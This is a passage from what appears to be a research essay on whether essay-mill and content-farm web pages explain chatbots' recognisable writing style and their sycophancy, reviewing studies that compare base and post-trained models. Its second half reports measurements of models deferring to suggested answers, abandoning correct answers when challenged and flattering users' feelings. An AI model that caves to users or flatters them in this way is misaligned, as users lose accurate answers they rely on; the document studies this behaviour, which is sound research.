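Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, checked whether overused words are common in likely training data. They identified 21 words, including "delves" and "underscores", that had spread quickly in biomedical abstracts since 2020 and that GPT-3.5 overused when it wrote such abstracts. The words were far more common in its output than in preprint abstracts, news text or Wikipedia. They were not especially common in any regional variety of English either, although most of those samples had only about a million words. None of the collections consisted of essay-mill or content-farm pages, so this evidence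 does not rule those pages out as a source of the overuse.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, a study of short stories, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) were able to look at the training data directly. They gave four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, five simple requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", and more than half mentioned a lighthouse.

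The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its Olmo 3 models, so the researchers could count the same words there. The table gives uses per million words.

| Word | Published novels | Fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data | Fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data | Stories by the four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |
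| clockmaker | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 108 |

Post-training is the more likely source, since the 11 words are more common there than in the pretraining data, but they are still rare. Of the 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 contain at least one of them, just under 4%. Those 3,053 stories are less than one in a million of all the documents Olmo 3 trained on.

Preference training could turn a small share into a large one. Suppose 4% of a model's stories are about lighthouses, and each round of training doubles the odds of a lighthouse story because raters slightly prefer it. The odds start at 1 to 24. After eight rounds they are 256 to 24, and 91% of the stories are about lighthouses. In Olmo 3's post-training data, the share of stories with one of the 11 words rises from 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the final reinforcement learning stage.

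Hamilton and Mimno have not shown that those stories cause the habit, because they did not retrain a model without them. The training data of the three commercial models is also secret. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and leaves lighthouse keepers as a safe choice.

The result still means that we can't safely infer how much a kind of text shapes a model's style from how common it is, so prevalence can't settle the style hypothesis. The 1,000 hypothetical essay mills that made up 0.12% of C4 could have a large influence if later training favoured their style, while a content farm with an eighth of a corpus's words could have almost none.

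### The same models before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it is more informative, because both were trained on the same web pages. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) split academic papers, news, fiction, blogs and other texts into passages of about 500 words. They gave each model a passage, asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the author's next passage on 66 features of grammar and vocabulary.

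The base versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to human rates, but the instruction-tuned versions and GPT-4o did not. They used two to five times as many present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", as humans did, and 1.5 to 2 times as many nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's passages. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning introduced these differences and that the choice of pretraining texts alone cannot explain them.

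*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reached a similar result with other models. The base version of Llama 3.1 matched human English style best overall, and the older base model davinci-002 also did very well.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, came closest to testing these pages. Their human texts included sample essays from the website IvyPanda and Medium articles on subjects such as self-improvement, along with news, fiction and scientific abstracts. Base and post-trained models wrote continuations from the same openings, and the researchers ran AI detectors on the continuations.

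*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how the two versions of the small model Llama 3.2 continued nearly 10,000 biomedical abstracts. The table combines results from both studies.

| Measure | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations that the detector Pangram flagged | 9.2% | 98.5% |
| Continuations that the detector GPTZero flagged | 2.9% | 84.5% |
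| "Nuanced", uses per million words | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| "Underscore" as a verb, uses per million words | 4.3 | 124.9 |

Twenty-eight of 32 words that earlier research had linked to AI writing were more common in the post-trained Llama's abstracts than in the base model's.

Part of the gap between the detection rates comes from the prompts, because the base models received plain text to continue while the post-trained models received a chat instruction. When Anand and colleagues gave three pairs of models identical plain text, post-training still raised the detection rate by 31 to 90 percentage points. Pangram's and GPTZero's figures are averages over all five kinds of text, so the rates for sample essays alone may differ.

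The researchers also measured how much of each continuation's wording appears in a large collection of public text from before 2023:

overlap = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) ÷ N

N is the number of words in the continuation, and ℓᵢ is the length of the longest run of words that starts at word i and appears in the collection. For a five-word text with runs of 3, 2, 1, 2 and 1 words, the overlap is 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8. In all five kinds of text, human writing had the most overlap, followed by writing from base models and then from post-trained models. If chatbots wrote by stringing together stock phrases from sample essays and search-engine articles, post-training should have increased the overlap.

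These results are compatible with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the model first learns the style from school essays and sales pages, and post-training later makes it the default. A base model can write in many styles, and it matches the human author here partly because its prompt contains 500 words, or at least an opening, by that author. The overlap measure cannot rule this version out, because a model can copy the structure of an essay without reusing its wording.

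### Human raters or example answers?

Juzek and Ward think the people who rate answers during post-training are a main cause of the overused words. AI companies often recruit these raters in Africa and Asia, so the researchers asked 400 people from similar countries, mostly in Africa, to choose between pairs of machine-written abstracts. One abstract in each pair had many of the words that post-training makes more common, and the other had few. People chose the abstract with many of these words 52.4% of the time.

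This evidence is weaker than it appears. The paper's main test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis accounts for differences between people and between pairs. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 56%, which includes an even split. The experiment therefore does not firmly establish a preference, though a slight one could still have a large effect after many rounds of training, as in the lighthouse example.

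If raters do influence a model's style, Kenyan schooling could have shaped ChatGPT's even without essay-mill text in its training data. A rater who had learned to admire phrases like "strode purposefully" might reward them. Either post-training or pretraining could then explain Olang's observation.

The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning are another possible source. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 that share one base model. For each prompt, they measured how much 16 answers differed in meaning. The table shows how each stage changed this variety in two of the versions, as a percentage of the base model's.

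| Stage | Reasoning version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38 | 34 |

The two versions went through the same kinds of training with different data. The reasoning version's examples came from only two other models, which may be why it lost so much variety in the first stage. Six other versions skipped the first two stages and kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. Pretraining cannot explain these differences, because it was identical for all 13.

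However, variety of meaning is different from style. The finished versions' answers were usually similar in content but at least as varied in wording. By contrast, *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that newer instruction-tuned models used a narrower range of vocabulary and grammar than older models when writing news. But it compared different generations of models, which differ in much more than post-training.

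### From chatbots back to the web

Commercial web pages can now also resemble chatbot writing because chatbots write many of them. Bestvater and colleagues counted typical features of AI writing in their Common Crawl samples, using only pages published after ChatGPT's release. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Feature | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
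|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 42.6 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
| Words typical of AI | 11.9 | 21.4 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| "Not just X" contrasts | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The word list combines "delve", "tapestry" and "testament" with ordinary words such as "key" and "significant", so its growth does not show how much "delve" alone increased. The first column is probably based on fewer pages than the others, because pages in those crawls counted only if they were at most a few months old. Even so, the vocabulary spread during 2023, while em dashes became much more common only from 2025, so different generations of chatbots may have had different writing styles.

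People also pick up these habits when they use language models. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, which found that the models made writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning.

Invented names are easier to trace than punctuation. For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models from three companies to make up experts, and the most common names differed by company. In 30 requests for a single expert, Claude Sonnet 4 produced "Elena Vasquez" 66% of the time. When asked for two people, it often paired her with "Marcus Chen". Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to produce "Aris Thorne", and GPT models "Elara Voss". Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced "Elena Vasquez" 6% of the time.

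Such large changes between versions suggest that the names depend on more than the web pages the models share. Pretraining may still contribute. Brzozowski and Chung cite an analysis by Guillaume Laforge, who found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 descriptions of science fiction books and attributed the name to training data.

The names have since spread to websites whose owners apparently never changed them. A Spanish-language site about volcanoes, which existed before language models, now introduces Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen as its expert team. A clinic lists Elena Vasquez among its staff, next to a stock photograph. The researchers also searched Zenodo, a public research archive, for papers from two journals that do not exist and found 1,655 records. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although they had not searched for her name. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling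 Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reports that another invented character has spread to self-published books, YouTube and fake news sites.

These pages can enter the next crawl, so a future base model might learn the name "Elena Vasquez" or the phrase "not just X" from the web before any post-training. A content farm article from 2026 that sounds like ChatGPT is therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT learned to write from content farms.

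### Telling the two causes apart

Separating the causes requires changing one stage of training while holding the other fixed.

- **Change the pretraining data.** Train one base model on a normal corpus and another on the same corpus with essay-mill and content-farm pages replaced by other text. Give both the same post-training. If the two assistants differ in style, the pages contribute to it.
- **Change the post-training data.** Give copies of one base model different example answers and preferences. If their styles follow those data, post-training is a cause.

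The corpus for the first experiment should date from before ChatGPT, or the pages will contain the style that the experiment is supposed to explain. People should also write the post-training data, because answers from an existing chatbot would teach both assistants its style and could hide any effect of the pages.

The researchers would also need a fair way to test the base models, such as the one in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). That study gives a base model three example answers before each question, once with their lists and bold type and once without, and compares the results with those from later stages of training. This helps separate the model's own habits from formatting it has copied from the examples.

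Nobody appears to have run the first experiment. The Olmo 3 comparison is close to the second, though it measured variety rather than style. That comparison and the differences between base and post-trained Llama models suggest that post-training is the main cause of the recognisable chatbot style. It is unclear whether the example answers, the raters or something else in post-training matters most.

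Essay mills and content farms may have helped models learn what a school essay or a sales page looks like. But schools, universities and ordinary businesses publish the same kinds of writing, so models could probably have learned both without essay mills or content farms.

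## Do these pages make models sycophantic?

Essay mills flatter and reassure readers in their adverts, and their writers argue whatever position the customer orders. A model trained on such pages might become sycophantic by learning to please the person it is writing for.

Essay mills' adverts are a more likely source of sycophancy than their sample essays, as with dishonesty. An essay in favour of school uniforms doesn't show that a customer asked for that side. An advert addresses its reader, and a model might imitate the obliging ghostwriter it describes. But the advert praises every reader alike and never responds to what a particular reader believes.

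As with accuracy and style, no one appears to have tested the effect of these pages directly. Researchers have studied the broader question of whether sycophancy comes from pretraining at all. If pretraining contributes little, no kind of web page can contribute much.

### An older dispute

In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's larger PaLM base models in 2023. But when a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models, the models showed little or no sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues (2023) pointed to human preferences instead, because raters often prefer well-written sycophantic answers.

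Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that much of this disagreement arose because the studies measured two different behaviours:

- **Deference** is moving towards an answer that the prompt suggests, as in "I think the answer is B".
- **Capitulation** is dropping an answer already given when the user objects.

### Deference in base models, capitulation after post-training

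Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different stages of training. The checkpoints came from five lineages, each consisting of a base model and models trained from it. All had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions. For deference, the researchers measured how far a suggestion moved the model's probabilities:

gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

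push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

Suppose a model gives answer C a probability of 80% and answer B 10%, a gap of 2.1 in natural log probability. After the user suggests B, the probabilities are 50% and 40%, and the gap is 0.2. The push toward B is 1.9, but the model still answers C. If it had started with a gap of 1.5, the same push would have changed its answer to B.

How often a model changes its answers depends on both how strongly a suggestion moves it and how confident it was beforehand. Post-training widened the gap between the model's first and second choices by a factor of about two to twenty, so a post-trained model can change its answers less often than its base model even if suggestions move it just as far.

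Suggestions influenced every base model, and a professor's opinion had more influence than that of a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Base models and their released descendants agreed in 196 of 200 cases across ten comparisons of this kind. However, much of this deference has little to do with pleasing anyone. Just mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing it.

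The models' tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged followed a different pattern. The researchers replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" and grouped the questions by how firmly the model had held its answer. The base models dropped at most 20% of answers in any group, except for Qwen2.5 on its less firmly held answers. The released models typically dropped more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones.

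This test worked on only three base models, because the OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter. Pressure from the user changed some of their answers too. When the user named an alternative answer, the base version of Llama 3.1 switched to it about half the time.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven misleading cues, including suggested answers and wrong examples, on base and post-trained models from five families. Four of the base models changed from a right answer to the suggested wrong one only 0.2% to 4% as often as their post-trained versions did. Yao and colleagues, however, found that a suggestion before the question changed the answers of firmer post-trained models less often than those of their base models.

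Different definitions explain only part of this conflict, since both studies used multiple-choice questions and largely the same models. The studies agree more closely on what happens inside the models. Gupta and colleagues found that an explicit suggestion left a clear trace in the base models' internal activity, though it rarely changed their answers. The other cues left very little trace.

### Three benchmarks at each stage

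Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, place the origin of sycophancy mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. They tested three model families on three benchmarks:

- **SycEval** measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question under a rebuttal.
- **The opinion test**, from Perez and colleagues, measures how often a model sides with a view the user has stated. A neutral model would score 50%.
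- **ELEPHANT** measures social sycophancy in advice, such as validating the user's feelings or avoiding direct guidance.

The table gives the scores as percentages, where higher means more sycophantic.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
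| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. This is good evidence that preference training was not the main cause of sycophancy in these models. But the comparison groups pretraining with supervised fine-tuning. Judging the effect of web pages requires separating the two, so the base models' scores need to be considered on their own.

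ELEPHANT measures the behaviour closest to the flattery in an advert, and models' scores on it rose by 27 to 35 points during supervised fine-tuning. On open-ended advice questions, the base models validated the user's feelings in 22% to 30% of answers, people in 19%, and the fine-tuned models in 65% to 84%. Many of the base models' answers were incoherent, but even among the coherent ones the rate was only 37% to 47%.

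The base models' opinion scores of about 72% may have an explanation other than sycophancy. In one question, a researcher called Mark introduces himself, says he disagrees with a claim about his field, and asks whether the reader agrees with it. The text ends with "Answer:", so a base model may be predicting what Mark would answer rather than adjusting its own answer to match his view.

SycEval seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, because its base models gave in to rebuttals more often than the finished ones. But the tests differ. SycEval's rebuttals state a wrong answer, and some support it with a claim of expertise or an invented citation. Half of them come before the question, so they measure deference. When a rebuttal came after an answer, the base model's prompt ended with "Revised Answer:", which suggests to a text predictor that the answer should change. That wording may account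 for some of the base models' high scores.

### The same preference stage, two results

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested an OLMo 3 model before and after preference training. They challenged its correct answers to 1,000 exam questions in 11 ways, some gentle and some forceful. Preference training raised the share of answers it abandoned from 12% to 32%. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points on SycEval.

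SycEval's stronger pressure probably hides some of the effect of preference training. The model already abandoned 87% of its correct medical answers before that training, so there was little room for an increase. Like Yao and colleagues, Blank and colleagues found that preference training slightly reduced capitulation in Tülu 3, so the effect depends on the data developers use.

An experiment with OLMo 3 shows how large that dependence can be. In some of its preference data, an answer from the large model Qwen3-32B is labelled better than one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to back down when challenged. A model trained on these pairs abandoned 35% of its correct answers. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that training favoured the small model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both versions had the same pretraining, so what OLMo 3 learned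 from web pages did not alone determine how often it backed down.

### Which questions a model yields on

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, including 504 from pretraining. They used 240 short moral accounts, including one about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves ("wrong" or "acceptable"), had the user reply, and checked whether the model's second verdict differed from the first.

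Models also change their verdicts without any pressure. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, a neutral remark from the user was followed by a changed verdict 46% of the time. Huang and Cai therefore subtracted this background rate:

capitulation = rate of change after an opposing opinion − rate of change after a neutral remark

SycEval has no such control, so some of the changes it counts may be ordinary inconsistency.

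In most lineages, capitulation was present before post-training. Across 29 of them, it changed by a median of 0.11 between the base model and the released one, rising in some and falling in others. This conflicts with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly keep their answers. One likely reason is that Huang and Cai tested models on verdicts someone else had written, while Yao and colleagues tested them on correct answers the models had given themselves. The number of options may also matter, since Yao and colleagues' base models capitulated more on a dataset with only two options, and the moral accounts have two.

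Even when a base model capitulates, ordinary web pages may not be the cause. Developers increasingly add instruction-style data to pretraining, so the behaviour may come from example conversations. When OLMo 3 7B's developers added such data late in pretraining, capitulation jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps. In Apertus 8B, capitulation stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with supervised fine-tuning. The timing varies between models, as K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first measured checkpoint.

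Huang and Cai also examined which accounts each model yielded on most. They tested whether an earlier checkpoint's pattern helped to predict the released model's, beyond what its answers without pressure already predicted:

predictive value = 1 − (prediction error with the earlier pattern ÷ prediction error without it)

A score of 0 means the earlier pattern does not help predict the released model's pattern, and 1 means it predicts it perfectly. The median for base models was 0.03. For six released models that had gone through preference training, their own checkpoints from that stage scored 0.85 to 0.98. The best checkpoint from a different training route with the same base scored at most 0.44.

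For the peanut account, two assistants built from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B responded very differently to an opposing opinion. It raised the probability of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own assistant.

If content farms taught a base model to give way on particular subjects, such as product claims, post-training would therefore probably change much of that pattern. The evidence is indirect, because the study covered moral accounts and factual claims but no shopping advice. The result also doesn't rule out that web text makes models give way more in general. Five models that went straight to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning, kept much more of the base model's pattern, with predictive values from 0.33 to 0.94.

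### Scoring training data for sycophancy

Yang and colleagues also scored samples of training data. They took 450 questions from the opinion test, paired each with a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic answer, and recorded the model's internal activity for both. The average difference gave a direction that should represent sycophancy. They then scored each training example by how far it moved the model's activity in that direction:

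score = (average activity on the example − average activity on all sampled training data) · direction

A positive score means the example lies further in the sycophantic direction than the average example. The table gives the average score for each stage. Scores can be compared only within a column.

| Training data | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | −0.069 | −0.077 | −0.034 |
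| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.025 | +0.052 | +0.014 |
| Preference training (preferred answers) | +0.025 | +0.066 | +0.001 |

Tülu 3's pretraining figure comes from substitute text, because Meta has not published the corpus behind its base model.

Pretraining text such as web pages scored much lower for sycophancy than chat answers, but this is weak evidence that it is less sycophantic. The score also reacts to other things. The highest-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consist of maths word problems. Replies that people wrote on Reddit scored lower than any pretraining source, which suggests that the score partly separates human writing from chatbot writing. And when the researchers added the direction to OLMo 3's activity, its sycophancy barely rose, from 27.2 to 28.0 out of 100.

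Comparing one web corpus with another avoids some of these problems. The researchers scored 1,000 documents from each source, and FineWeb-Edu averaged slightly higher than DCLM in the two models that scored both corpora (−0.061 against −0.083 in SmolLM3). DCLM's classifier lets through more spam and advertising, so DCLM should have scored higher if adverts dominated the scores. However, spam and adverts make up so little of either corpus that an average over all pages could easily miss their effect.

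The study did not divide pretraining documents by type of page, so it has no separate sycophancy scores for adverts, sample essays or how-to articles. No other study appears to have made this division either.

Scoring pages one at a time could also miss the cause of sycophancy. In the OLMo 3 preference data that more than doubled capitulation, Blank and colleagues found no example of an assistant giving in to a false correction. Removing the pairs that seemed most responsible, up to 60,000 of roughly 260,000, had little effect. Such filtering works better when the harmful examples stand out. *Concept Influence* (2026) used related methods to reduce sycophancy in models fine-tuned on datasets known to cause misbehaviour.

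### What is left for web pages to explain

Pretraining seems to teach models what sycophancy is. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted a sycophancy direction from OLMo 3 after only 0.22% of its pretraining, and adding that early direction to the released model still made it more sycophantic. But the researchers obtained the direction by describing a sycophantic character and having the model continue the text, and a model can learn to portray a flatterer from novels or forum arguments without flattering anyone by default.

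Web text is also a likely source of deference. When a page states an answer, the rest of the page usually agrees with it, so treating a claim as evidence helps a model predict the text. Textbooks, news articles and forums all follow this pattern, and essay mills and content farms would account for a small part of the effect.

Sample essays and farm articles seem unlikely to teach capitulation, because they rarely show someone answering a question, hearing an objection and backing down. Example conversations come much closer to this. Flattery is the behaviour that adverts could most plausibly teach, but most of the flattery measured on ELEPHANT appeared only with supervised fine-tuning.

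Machine-written pages could also make models sycophantic, though more indirectly. Qwen2.5's base model was the exception in Gupta and colleagues' study, following misleading cues about one and a half times as often as its post-trained version. Its developers had used earlier assistants to write some of its pretraining text. Gupta and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason but could not test it. Content farms now publish chatbot text too, so their pages might pass on some of an assistant's habits, although an article shows fewer of those habits than a conversation would.

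A direct test could start by scoring essay-mill adverts, sample essays, farm articles and university writing guides from the same corpus, all as plain text of similar length. Researchers could then train small base models with and without each kind of page, leaving out all instruction-style data, and test each model with a suggested answer, a bare objection and a neutral remark. If adverts make models sycophantic, the model trained on them should change its answers more often than the others after the objection, but not after the neutral remark.
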